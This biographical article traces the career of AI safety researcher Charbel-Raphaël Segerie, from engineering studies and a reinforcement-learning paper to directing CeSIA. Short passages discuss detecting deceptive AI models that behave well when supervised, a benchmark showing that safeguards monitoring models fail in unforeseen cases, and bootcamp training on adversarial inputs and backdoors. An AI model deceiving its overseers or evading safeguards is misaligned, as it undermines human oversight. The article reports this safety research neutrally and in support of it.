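# Charbel-Raphaël Segerie: from French engineering training to directing CeSIA

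## Engineering studies, research internships and a start-up, 2017 to 2022

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (also spelled Ségerie) is an AI safety researcher and teacher in Paris. He is the executive director of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), the French Center for AI Safety, which he co-founded in 2024.

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. The field has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose where money and careers do the most good, and treat AI risk as one of their main causes. Segerie came to AI safety from applied mathematics. Before 2022 he had studied engineering and machine learning, worked on brain imaging, co-written a paper on a mathematical model of animal needs, and joined a start-up that built a search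 engine for scientific papers. Most of the evidence for these years comes from Segerie's own CV, personal website and some public code. The paper and a few outside pages support parts of this account.

### Studies, contests and internships

Segerie's CV lists an engineering degree from 2017 to 2019 at École nationale des ponts et chaussées, one of the best-known grandes écoles. Many French engineers train at these selective schools, which are separate from the ordinary universities. Most students enter them by competitive examination after two years of preparatory classes. The CV lists nothing for the next year, then the MVA (Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage) from 2020 to 2021. The MVA is a selective master's programme in machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay, one of the écoles normales supérieures, which prepare students mainly for research and teaching.

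While at École des Ponts, Segerie entered KIRO, a hackathon in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, routing and other problems of using limited resources well. According to *Sponsoring the KIRO*, a page for prospective sponsors by the school's Axel Parmentier, students have run the event since 2018 and about 200 people take part each year, half of them from the school. A company supplies simplified versions of a real problem and pays for the prizes. In 2018, teams had to schedule aircraft for Air France. In 2019, they had to connect 5G antennas in large French cities by optical fibre. On the website, Segerie presents the code for both problems as winning solutions, the second in an "extended competition". This may have been the two-month project on the hackathon's topic that Parmentier also sets for about 90 students. The sponsors' page lists Air France as a past partner but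 doesn't name the winners, so the only evidence for the wins is Segerie's own account.

During an internship at a company named PriceMoove, Segerie developed a software library for microeconomic inference using hierarchical Bayesian methods. He gives no date for the internship. A Bayesian model starts from a prior estimate and revises it as data arrive. A hierarchical one also shares information between related estimates, so a shop with few sales of one product can draw on data about similar products. Segerie writes that he is "very proud of it", but the code is proprietary and nobody outside the company can inspect it.

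Segerie's interest in Bayesianism had an earlier source in *The Equation of Knowledge*, a book on the subject by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. In a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where people had argued about AI risk for years, Segerie wrote that reading the book when it came out in French prompted both the discovery of the forum and the move to a master's degree in machine learning. This is the earliest sign in the record of contact with a community that worried about advanced AI, but it is weak evidence because the comment is about probability, not risk. The old projects on Segerie's website also reflect the Bayesian interest. One implements belief propagation, an algorithm that computes probabilities across a network of linked variables. Another studies whether the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new case by its resemblance to old ones, is consistent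 with the Bayesian axioms.

In 2021 Segerie was a research intern in Saclay, south of Paris, with the Parietal team of Inria, the national computer science institute, and at NeuroSpin, the brain-imaging centre of the French atomic energy commission. According to the CV, the work covered statistical methods for EEG and fMRI, as well as brain-computer interfaces. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, and a brain-computer interface turns such signals into commands for a machine. Segerie's biography in ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026), a seminar announcement, also lists Inria and NeuroSpin, but speakers tend to supply such biographies themselves.

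Two pieces of code on the website suggest what the brain-imaging work involved, though the website does not link either to the internship and both could be coursework. One is an efficient implementation of all-resolution inference, a method for analysing fMRI scans. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes called voxels, and if a researcher tests each one for activity, some will look active by chance. Standard corrections often let the researcher conclude only that a cluster of voxels contains some activity somewhere. All-resolution inference puts a lower bound on the share of active voxels in any region, even one the researcher picked after looking at the data. The other is a solution to a past Inria competition on brain-computer interfaces, which Segerie estimates would have come fourth in the original contest.

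### The paper on homeostatic reinforcement learning

The earliest publication on the CV also concerns the brain, but it is theoretical. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) presents a simulated agent that learns to keep its bodily variables near their ideal levels. Hugo Laurençon, the lead author, did the work during an internship at a neuroscience laboratory of the École normale supérieure in Paris. Segerie is the second of four authors, and his affiliation is given as ENS Paris-Saclay, which fits the dates of the MVA. The paper does not list each author's contribution.

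In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. The programmer usually decides what earns a reward, but animals have no programmer, so a neuroscientist who applies the theory to them has to explain where their rewards come from. One answer begins with homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar or water close to a set point. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce their "drive", a measure of how far the body has strayed from its set points. Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals eat before they are hungry. In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (Gutkin also co-wrote the 2021 paper) combined it with reinforcement learning by defining reward as a reduction in drive, so that an agent planning for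 future reward can eat before it needs to.

In their version, the agent's internal state stayed fixed whenever it did nothing, so once it reached its set point it could stay there indefinitely without acting. Time also moved in regular steps, one per action, and the model could not represent the difference between a short delay and a long one. Laurencon and colleagues removed both restrictions. Their model runs in continuous time, and the agent uses up its reserves whether or not it acts, so it has to keep correcting its internal state.

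Write $\delta$ for the list of gaps between each internal variable and its set point. The drive is the length of that list taken as a vector, $d(\delta)=\sqrt{\delta^T\delta}$, and the reward at each instant is the rate at which the drive falls, $r(t)=-\frac{d}{dt}d(\delta(t))$. Let $V$ be the total future reward and $J$ the total future drive. Both totals discount later moments by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 per unit of time. Integration by parts then gives

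$$V = d(\delta_t) + \ln(\gamma)\,J.$$

The agent's present drive $d(\delta_t)$ is already fixed and $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative, so the behaviour that maximises $V$ also minimises $J$. Seeking reward and seeking stability are therefore the same problem. Keramati and Gutkin had proved this for discrete steps, and the 2021 paper extends the proof to continuous time.

Under this definition of reward, an agent that lacks three units of food and nothing else gets a reward of 1 per unit from its first mouthfuls. If it also lacks four units of water, its distance from the set point is 5, by Pythagoras, and the same food brings only 3/5, or 0.6, so thirst makes food less rewarding. If it had instead eaten three units too many and still lacked the water, more food would at first bring −0.6 per unit, a punishment. The paper derives these effects in general form and matches them to animal experiments,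 including findings that hunger suppresses an animal's responses for water. The derivation holds over intervals short enough that the body's own drift is negligible.

To show that an agent could learn all this from scratch, they needed an algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, becomes unreliable when time steps are very small, so they worked from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time condition for optimal behaviour:

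$$-\ln(\gamma)\,J^*(\zeta)=\min_a\left[d(\zeta,u_a)+\frac{\partial J^*}{\partial \zeta}\cdot f(\zeta,u_a)\right].$$

Here $\zeta$ is the state of the agent and its surroundings, $u_a$ is the effect of action $a$, and $f$ describes how the state changes. The best action minimises the sum of immediate discomfort and the change in expected future discomfort. The agent is given its drive at the start but has to learn $f$ and $J$. It estimates each with a neural network and corrects both networks after every step. It usually takes the action that is best according to its current estimates, but occasionally picks one at random to explore.

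The test took place in a closed two-dimensional space with resources at fixed points, each serving a different bodily need. The agent could walk, run, turn, sleep, or consume a nearby resource. Movement built up muscle fatigue, which first ruled out running and then walking, and a separate sleep fatigue eventually left sleep as the only possible action. After training, the network's estimate of $J$ for an agent short of one resource was lower near that resource, so the network had learned which places were good for which need.

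The simulation is modest evidence, though the proof does not depend on it. The results are a set of maps and a general observation that the agent learned to find what it needed, with no rival algorithm for comparison. The paper describes the algorithm as a proof of concept and deliberately leaves out the usual techniques for improving learning. The simulated environment had no randomness and no other agents, and according to the paper, learning may fail to converge when there are many internal variables.

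The collaboration continued after Segerie had changed fields. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) has seven authors, the original four plus researchers from BITS Pilani in Goa, India. Segerie is listed fourth, and his CV names only the original four.

### Omniscience

From 2021 to 2022 Segerie was chief technology officer of Omniscience, a five-person start-up trying to semi-automate literature reviews, which are surveys of earlier research. The team's undated account, *How we built a Google Scholar Engine on a 16Go RAM VM* (omniscience.academy), describes the project after eight months. It began with four students, none of whom knew how to build a website. They had up to $10,000 of cloud-computing credits from Amazon and gave themselves about ten months to make something better than Google Scholar, whose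 results they found poorly organised. Microsoft had announced that it would close its academic search engine at the end of 2021, which seemed to leave an opening.

The product was for students and for researchers changing topic. A search was meant to return the founding papers of a field, the main questions its researchers ask, and a map of neighbouring disciplines showing how many people worked in each. The team also planned a dashboard to compare each question's importance with the effort spent on it. In medicine, for instance, they wanted to see whether research on each disease was in proportion to the harm it does. Effective altruists ask a similar question about money and careers, though the team did not mention the movement.

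Before anyone typed a query, language models summarised each abstract and extracted the question the paper answered. The software then converted the title, abstract and question into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It converted each user's query the same way, then fetched about a thousand papers that were close to it in meaning and matched its keywords. According to omniscience.academy's explanation alongside the public code, the engine ranked these papers by citations and novelty, with a bonus for those that other good papers had cited. It labelled papers "seminal" if they had links to at least three other important papers in the results. The team said the label missed many papers that deserved it but was rarely wrong.

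Memory was the main engineering obstacle. Fast search normally keeps the whole index in a computer's working memory, which is expensive to rent. The team tried about 20 kinds of index and chose one that could stay on a solid-state disk while the machine read only the parts a query needed. The entire engine could then run on a rented machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, though 16 was more comfortable. omniscience.academy also reported that its pipeline indexed papers 100 times faster than the open-source tools of the day, and that economists who compared its results with Google Scholar's were surprised by their quality. It published no figures from that comparison. The team conceded that searches were slow, that the database was incomplete and that it could not beat Google on papers from the previous two months. Part of the data came from Microsoft's academic service, a competitor whose closure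 was also going to cut off that source.

The site no longer works. Segerie says this is because "the technology was not mature enough at the time", and the technical record gives this some support. The team considered GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, too expensive for generating questions at scale, and had to improvise a cheaper method. Tools of the kind they had in mind now exist. The assistant *Perspicacité*, from the French public research laboratory HolobiomicsLab, uses several AI agents to search the literature across a range of databases.

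But while the project was still running, the team wrote that academics and doctoral students spend hours on literature reviews, yet "nobody really intends to pay for a search engine". Better language models would not have changed that. Perspicacité is free, open-source software, so its existence does not show that Omniscience would have found paying customers a few years later. Segerie's explanation is probably right about the product, but it leaves out people's unwillingness to pay for it.

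The team released its code for others to reuse. In 2022 Segerie turned to AI safety and joined EffiSciences, a new French non-profit that aimed to direct scientific research toward major global problems.

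## Teaching AI safety at EffiSciences, 2022 to 2024

Siméon Campos, Jérémy Andréoletti and others founded EffiSciences in January 2022. By June 2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees, and it worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Segerie headed the AI safety unit until 2024 and was its main teacher. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023), a review of the unit's first year, provides much of the evidence for this period. Segerie co-wrote it while EffiSciences was raising money, so the successes it reports call for more caution than the failures it admits.

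Campos later founded SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. Two online profiles, the OECD's *Siméon Campos* and the Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*, name him as a co-founder of EffiSciences, and the second credits the organisation with training hundreds of French students in AI safety. Andréoletti, a doctoral student in computational biology at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, also helped start an effective altruism group there. The school's student group, Altruisme Efficace ENS Ulm, holds introductory meetings and develops projects that combine effective altruism with academic research. EffiSciences set out to do something similar on a larger scale, though its mission statement doesn't mention effective altruism.

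Segerie's CV and website list his move from Omniscience to EffiSciences but don't explain why he made it or how he came to head the unit. The nearest thing to an explanation is in a 2023 essay on interpretability, a branch of AI safety research. Segerie wrote that he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to "recycle" it, and took up interpretability without asking many questions. This explains his choice of interpretability but not why he entered AI safety.

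### The Turing Seminar

In 2022 Segerie began teaching the Turing Seminar, an accredited course for students of the MVA master's programme, ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm. It had ten two-hour sessions and, by the unit's count, about 1,001 slides. The first sessions covered what the best AI systems could do. Segerie then turned to threat models, accounts of how such systems might cause serious harm, and finished with the inner workings of image-recognition networks and of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Segerie adapted much of the material from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course, adding exercises and ten-minute discussions for academic use.

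Segerie's CV calls this the first university-accredited course on general-purpose AI safety in the EU, but that is uncertain. When CeSIA announced its own creation in December 2024, it claimed only that the course was the first in France. A footnote added "and in the European Union?", and a later passage suggested, again with a question mark, that the course might be the first in continental Europe since 2022. Segerie's short biography on his website calls it "one of the only" such courses in the EU. The CV offers no new evidence to justify the stronger claim. That claim may still be true, since few European universities taught the subject in 2022, but establishing it would require a survey of their courses.

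The unit also condensed the seminar into a less technical one-day training. It ran three of these for 45 students, at a cost of about €100 each for food, and came to see them as a good way to find candidates for its bootcamp.

### ML4Good

The unit thought the bootcamp, ML4Good, was its most successful programme. It was modelled on MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran in Berkeley. According to his website, Segerie was a teaching assistant at MLAB and at ARENA, an advanced training programme in London.

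EffiSciences compressed MLAB's three-week technical programme into ten days. In the evenings, participants went through a summary of the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings and heard talks by researchers. Dana and colleagues defended the shorter format, arguing that a camp does most of its good by getting people started in AI safety and that participants could learn more machine learning afterwards. The shorter format also made the camp much cheaper than MLAB.

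An early schedule for EffiSciences' *ML for Good* camp set a fast pace. On the first day, participants learned the basics of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and used it to write an image-recognition network. On the second, they programmed several optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's internal numbers during training, and then learned to attack networks with misleading inputs and hidden backdoors. On the third, they built GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. They spent the next three days on experiments with language models, reinforcement learning and interpretability. The schedule did not turn to the AI safety literature until the seventh day, and the rest of the camp was for projects. Applicants needed some coding experience, the equivalent of a year of higher education that included mathematics, and a desire to improve the world.

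A typical camp brought two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees to a rented house in the countryside and began with about seven hours of technical work a day. *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, by a participant with no other tie to the programme, describes activities from 9am to 9pm on most days, with breaks.

### What the first year achieved

By June 2023 the unit had reached 700 students, and 30 of them were already turning their careers toward AI safety research or field-building, which means recruiting and training others for the field. Dana and colleagues gave these figures for each activity:

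| Activity | Events | Students | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 2 camps | 36 | 16 highly involved in AI safety |
| Turing Seminar | 3 courses | 40 | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| Training days | 3 | 45 | no figure |
| EffiSciences' hackathons | 2 | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | several | 250 | about 10 still in contact |
| Study groups | 4 groups | 20 | "did not work well" |

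The attendance figures add up to about 540, so the total of 700 probably includes smaller events and four hackathons that the unit hosted for Apart Research.

"Highly involved" covered people doing internships or policy work in AI safety, but also people still studying the subject or writing blog posts about it. The unit therefore also estimated how much full-time work in the coming months would exist only because of its programmes. For the two ML4Good camps, the estimate was 7.4 "counterfactual" full-time workers, or 3.7 per camp.

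Dana and colleagues didn't calculate a cost per additional full-time worker, but their figures imply roughly €4,400. The camps cost about €900 per participant, or about €32,400 for 36 participants, and the review estimated that they produced 7.4 additional full-time workers. If that is even approximately right, it's very cheap. But the 7.4 was a forecast by the people who ran the camps, with no comparison group of similar students who didn't attend. People who give up ten days to study AI safety are already unusually interested in it, and some would have entered the field anyway. If the true effect was half as large, the cost per worker doubles to about €8,800. The review also doesn't make clear whether the €900 includes the organisers' time.

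The comparison between programmes is more reliable than any single figure because the same people applied the same standard to all of them, and it was unfavourable to much of what they had tried. The two hackathons were about robustness, meaning whether an AI system still behaves as intended when conditions differ from those in its training. They cost about €12,000 in total and produced three highly involved people, or €4,000 per person, compared with about €2,000 per person for the camps. Dana and colleagues concluded that the hackathons had taken too much time and money, and that students should have discussed the risks of AI instead of writing code.

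They also said openly that the seminar hadn't been an efficient way to engage people. One reason was that many of the best students wanted an internship in France and couldn't find one in AI safety. The unit kept the course because it brought credibility with the universities. That is a sensible reason, but credibility is harder to check than the number of students.

The study groups failed more completely. In November 2022 the unit formed four groups of five, mostly from people who had been to a camp, and left them to work on their own projects. The remote groups had trouble scheduling meetings and soon stopped holding them. Some participants ran out of time or motivation once they were on their own. They could ask for help, but nobody did. Weekly in-person meetings at ENS Ulm did better, growing from a couple of people to about 15. They included a talk, a discussion and time to work together.

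The unit could interest students and train them, but there were few internships or doctoral positions for them to move into. It planned to offer internships itself, look into opening a research laboratory in Paris, and do more work on AI governance.

### The case against interpretability

*Interpretability* (Salle and Segerie, 2024) describes the aim of interpretability research as understanding the inner workings of neural networks, which engineers can build and train but often cannot explain. Segerie taught the subject in the seminar and at the camps. In August 2023 he published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long essay in which he doubted that the research would do much to make AI safe. The doubt had come up at one of his talks, when someone in the audience asked what the point of interpretability was.

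Many researchers hoped that interpretability would expose deception, where a model behaves well under supervision but would pursue other aims if it had the chance. Segerie thought simpler methods would expose it first. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would more likely have done so by prompting the model and watching what it did than through interpretability. He also borrowed an argument from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power might not contain any plan to do so, so there may be nothing to find by inspecting it.

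Segerie's second argument concerned "enumerative safety", the proposal to list every feature a model has learned and check the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns looks the same whether the model is dangerous or can just recognise a gun. Segerie argued that danger lies in what a whole system can do, such as hacking or manipulating people, and that inspecting the parts separately would miss it. The work was also very slow. One of the best-known studies had explained why GPT-2 ends a certain kind of sentence with "Mary" and not "John". It produced a large, incomplete diagram that didn't show why the model was considering names at all.

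He also objected to how much talent interpretability was absorbing. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA were on the subject, and Segerie admitted that he had steered too many students toward it himself. He wanted more work on governance, and on keeping AI systems' reasoning in plain English that people can monitor. He thought that understanding models better might even do harm by helping companies build more powerful ones. He also argued that understanding them would not by itself make them safe, since atomic bombs are well understood and still dangerous.

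*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* drew 92 comments. In one of the most prominent, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody can foresee the uses of a real breakthrough, any more than people could have listed the applications of electricity before they knew what it was. Segerie, who posts as Charbel-Raphaël, answered that this "proves too much", since it would excuse any line of research from explaining how it will help. I think Segerie's answer works against a general appeal to surprise, but Ngo also argued more specifically that interpretability looked like the best route to a principled understanding of how these systems work. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. A former organiser of ARENA replied that the final projects existed to teach engineering and teamwork, so their subjects were a poor guide to where the participants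 would end up. Another critic, whom Segerie had quoted on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, thought the alternatives were harder still.

On 23 September 2023 Segerie held a public debate on interpretability with Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher in the field at Apollo Research. The transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, came out that October. Bushnaq began by agreeing that most published interpretability work was very bad. He thought researchers had been looking at the wrong units, and compared neurons to the transistors in a laptop. Someone with a record of every transistor would learn nothing by asking which one belonged to the web browser; they would first have to translate the activity into something like program code. Bushnaq thought a similar translation existed for neural networks.

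Lucius Bushnaq argued that neural networks must be running something simpler than their size suggests, because they cope with material they haven't seen before. A polynomial with as many adjustable numbers as GPT-3, 175 billion, could fit the training text but would fail on anything new, because it would only have stored the data. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, Segerie objected that some skills may have no short description. Good chess players, for example, memorise many endgames. Bushnaq accepted this but compared such memories to a hard disk, which one can set aside while studying the program that uses it. Segerie still thought it would be easier to write a transparent system from scratch than to decipher an opaque one.

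Bushnaq's argument is a good reason to believe that a simpler description exists, but a weaker reason to believe that people can find it. He declined to explain his method in public because he thought the details could be dangerous.

Segerie has since partly conceded to his critics. In a later review posted under his essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect and that progress looked more feasible than he had thought, mainly because of the success of sparse autoencoders. These break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. He still saw big problems with the method and stood by the essay's recommended priorities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has gone further and written that recent breakthroughs give interpretability a real chance of success. Segerie was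 too pessimistic about what researchers could find inside a network, but his doubts about the usefulness of their findings were better founded, and others still share them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, reports mounting concern that much of the research has had no practical impact, and proposes judging the research by the decisions it makes possible.

### The survey of RLHF

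In 2023, Segerie also co-wrote a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make a language model behave as people want. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Segerie's CV lists the survey as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, with Stephen Casper as first author. As the title indicates, its thesis is that researchers may yet solve some of the method's problems, but others are limits of the method itself.

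RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) has a chapter on what happens when tasks become too complex for that, and on proposals such as breaking tasks into smaller pieces or having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

### The textbook and the spread of the bootcamps

The *AI Safety Atlas* is the textbook that grew out of the Turing Seminar. Its nine chapters cover AI capabilities and risks, then strategy and governance, then technical subjects, ending with interpretability. In an appeal on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects, the team explained that AI safety courses relied on blog posts and papers that varied in style and difficulty. They wanted to replace these with one continuous text.

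AI Safety Atlas' *Impact*, the project's own results page, gives a total of more than 1,000 students. The annual figures include about 100 at the two ENS schools and 250 at ML4Good, so many of these students came through programmes that Segerie had started. Better evidence of outside demand comes from a course at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, with 30 to 50 students each time, and from AI Safety Collab, an online programme with more than 300 students in one quarter of 2025. The Vancouver course isn't entirely separate from the project, since the *Atlas* thanks the course's organiser. A further figure of 7,300 independent readers a year is a projection.

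ML4Good spread to more countries. Participants in the first French camp formed a group in Lausanne, which ran its own camp in February 2023, and another camp followed in Germany. By December 2024 CeSIA counted more than ten camps and was handing the programme to a dedicated organisation. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* announced a July 2025 camp that required no technical knowledge, and its list of countries also included the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy. *Spring '26 bootcamps* advertised camps in France, Germany, South Africa and Canada. ML4Good planned four more for September and October 2026, one in the UK and three in France, each lasting eight days and taking about 20 people. Two of the four were on governance and strategy.

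Segerie writes on his CV that there have been more than 20 repeat camps and that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. The first two camps each produced eight highly involved people, by the unit's generous definition, and 3.7 additional full-time workers. At those rates, 20 camps would yield about 160 highly involved people and 74 additional full-time workers. For the total to reach hundreds of new careers, later camps must have done considerably better than the first two, or CeSIA's other work must have supplied many of the recruits. Segerie also reports a 98% recommendation rate, which is good evidence that participants liked the camps but doesn't show how many changed careers.

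## Founding and directing CeSIA, 2024 to 2026

In the spring of 2024 Segerie and Alexandre Variengien founded CeSIA, with Segerie as executive director. CeSIA went ahead with the governance work that the EffiSciences unit had planned. It also took over the bootcamps, the university course and the textbook, and added technical research, public outreach and policy work. By 2026 policy had become its main activity.

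### Out of EffiSciences

CeSIA has given two dates for its founding. It wrote in its December 2024 announcement that it began in March 2024, but its fundraising page on Manifund gives the date as May 2024 and names EffiSciences as the founder. Neither page explains the difference, but CeSIA did not separate from EffiSciences on a single, clear date. Florent Berthet, who was both executive director of EffiSciences and CeSIA's first head of operations, told a prospective donor to give the money to EffiSciences because CeSIA had not yet registered as a separate non-profit.

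Variengien became head of research. He was the second author of the study of GPT-2 and the names "Mary" and "John", which Segerie had used less than a year earlier to show how slowly interpretability research moved. An OECD profile describes him as co-founder and head of research, but CeSIA's December announcement lists him as a collaborator, which suggests that he had already left the staff. The first team also included Manuel Bimich, who had been with the EffiSciences unit since its early days, and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University who worked part-time as scientific director.

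The Manifund appeal set out a budget of $338,000 for the first 12 months, of which the team had already raised $150,000. The budget included $212,000 in salaries for the equivalent of six full-time staff, or about $35,000 each, which is not much for people who could have worked in the AI industry.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked in a comment on the appeal why such a small, new organisation was attempting advocacy, research and field-building all at once, and whether it would take on too much. Berthet agreed that it might, but said that the activities supported each other, that more than 15 volunteers were helping, and that trying several things would show which to drop. He also admitted that CeSIA had not yet started policy advocacy proper and was still recruiting someone to do it.

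By December 2024 CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers. It listed its main funders as Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a recently established Swedish foundation that it didn't name. It didn't publish the grant amounts. Some of the money was for general running costs and some for particular projects, and the European Commission's Erasmus+ programme had paid for some of the bootcamps. In his 2026 CV, Segerie puts the team at seven, so CeSIA took on much more work over those years without growing.

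### Why coordination, and why France

CeSIA was founded on the argument that AI safety is fundamentally a coordination problem, in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but nobody wants to hold back alone. An AI company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Better tests don't remove that pressure, since somebody still has to decide to use them. CeSIA therefore thought technical research could not solve the problem by itself, and expected that policymakers' and the public's poor understanding of the risks would hold up whatever solutions researchers found.

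The first half of this is more convincing than the second. People can understand a coordination problem and still be caught in it. Fishing crews, for example, often know that they are overfishing. If the root of the problem is coordination, education can only help indirectly, by making it easier for politicians to pass rules that bind everyone. CeSIA did see public outreach partly in this way, writing that policymakers are often swayed by the worries of their families and colleagues. But its premise was always a better argument for regulation than for bootcamps, and its later change of emphasis follows naturally from that premise.

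The case for working in France rested on the country's importance to the AI industry. Meta, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and OpenAI all had research centres or offices there. The French government had expressed serious reservations during negotiations over the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It also strongly advocated open-source models, which anyone can download and which CeSIA worried would make misuse harder to control. France was also due to host the next international AI summit, in February 2025.

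All this made France important but difficult to persuade. Its government had a national AI industry to protect, which gave it a reason to resist rules that might slow that industry down. CeSIA had listed "bad economic incentives" among the likely causes of failure in its Manifund appeal.

### The Paris summit

CeSIA began its summit work in 2024 and co-organised a symposium in Paris that year. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Dan Nechita, who had worked on the AI Act at the European Parliament. According to CeSIA, the panellists were all interested in "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI that governments would agree to prohibit whatever their benefits. Segerie later built an international campaign around this idea.

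CeSIA also held round tables whose participants included Mistral AI, the OECD, and France's data protection authority and national cybersecurity agency. One series of these, the Turing Dialogues, was an official side event of the summit. Segerie's CV names the UN and two research organisations, GovAI and METR, as partners in an official side event. CeSIA also submitted evidence to the summit's expert consultation, and said that the final report to the organisers cited it 11 times.

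That is good access for an organisation less than a year old, but it had little visible effect on the outcome. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron declared that Europe and France would "accelerate". CeSIA judged in a 2026 newsletter, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, that the summit had made no significant progress on coordinating against the risks.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. According to his CV, Segerie contributed to all three rounds of drafting the Code, with recommendations "included verbatim" in the final draft. This would be CeSIA's most concrete influence on policy, but the CV doesn't identify the passages. Segerie's OECD profile also mentions his work on the Code, but not what resulted from it. Charles Martinet, who later became CeSIA's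 head of policy, had been an independent expert on the Code, according to the OECD.

Segerie wrote in a LessWrong comment that the Act and the Code might be insufficient but contained good elements that would reduce the risks if companies applied them. He expected they wouldn't, "because of internal deployment", meaning that a company can use its most capable model itself, for instance to speed up its research, without putting it on sale.

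### YouTube and BELLS

CeSIA advised, worked with or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed three million views within a month. Segerie's CV now lists a video on AI risks with four million views. CeSIA calculated that three million views amounted to almost 10% of French YouTube users, assuming that half the population uses the site. That is about right if each view came from a different person in France, but some people watch twice and many French speakers live elsewhere, so 10% is an upper limit. Even a third of that would be far more people than the courses and bootcamps had reached. CeSIA gave no evidence of what viewers took away from the video.

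CeSIA's main technical project was BELLS, a benchmark for safeguards, which are separate programs meant to detect misuse or failures by monitoring a language model's inputs and outputs. Most evaluations test the model itself rather than its safeguards. BELLS showed that existing safeguards often fail in situations their developers had not anticipated. CeSIA presented the benchmark in 2024 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and the OECD included it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

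CeSIA was unusually frank that it hoped its research would create "new narratives" to present when discussing AI risks. The narrative it drew from BELLS was that evaluations and safeguards "are not ready yet". An organisation that chooses its research partly for its use in advocacy has a reason to prefer alarming results. This doesn't make the result wrong, and other researchers can run a benchmark themselves, which they can't do with most policy claims.

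For a second, more speculative project, Segerie and a co-author named Gédéon wrote a report on "constructability", the idea that engineers might one day build a very general AI out of ordinary, readable program code. CeSIA described the work as "very exploratory". Segerie had already made a similar argument in the debate with Bushnaq.

### From education to binding rules

In December 2024 CeSIA described four areas of work, the first of which was academic field-building. Segerie's 2026 CV describes three tracks: France, Europe and international agreements. Education is not among them, though the CV still lists the textbook as part of CeSIA's work. ML4Good also moved to its own organisation, so CeSIA had to some extent narrowed its work, as Berthet had told Nanda it might need to.

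CeSIA was openly impatient with voluntary commitments after the fourth international AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") counted 15 uses of the word "voluntary" in the final declaration and called for an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set common red lines and check that countries and companies respected them.

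The same newsletter contains some of the best evidence for CeSIA's founding argument. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all spoken in favour of some form of international oversight or shared standards within days of one another. Yet Anthropic had dropped a promise never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures because of competitive pressure, even though its leaders almost certainly understood the risks.

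In May 2026 a colleague of Segerie's set out the new strategy in a CeSIA recruitment post, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*. The goal for the next 18 months, roughly to the end of 2027, was to "build the institutional capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones". It had four parts: precise technical definitions of how much risk is too much, evaluations that don't depend on the companies' goodwill, disclosure required by law, and international coordination. CeSIA could meet this goal as worded without any new binding rule coming into force.

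The post compared AI companies with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers that financial innovation had not made the world safer. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called his premise "slightly Luddite". Banks used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses, and firms paid the credit rating agencies that graded their products. Supervisors in a voluntary programme could inspect a bank's books but couldn't force it to change.

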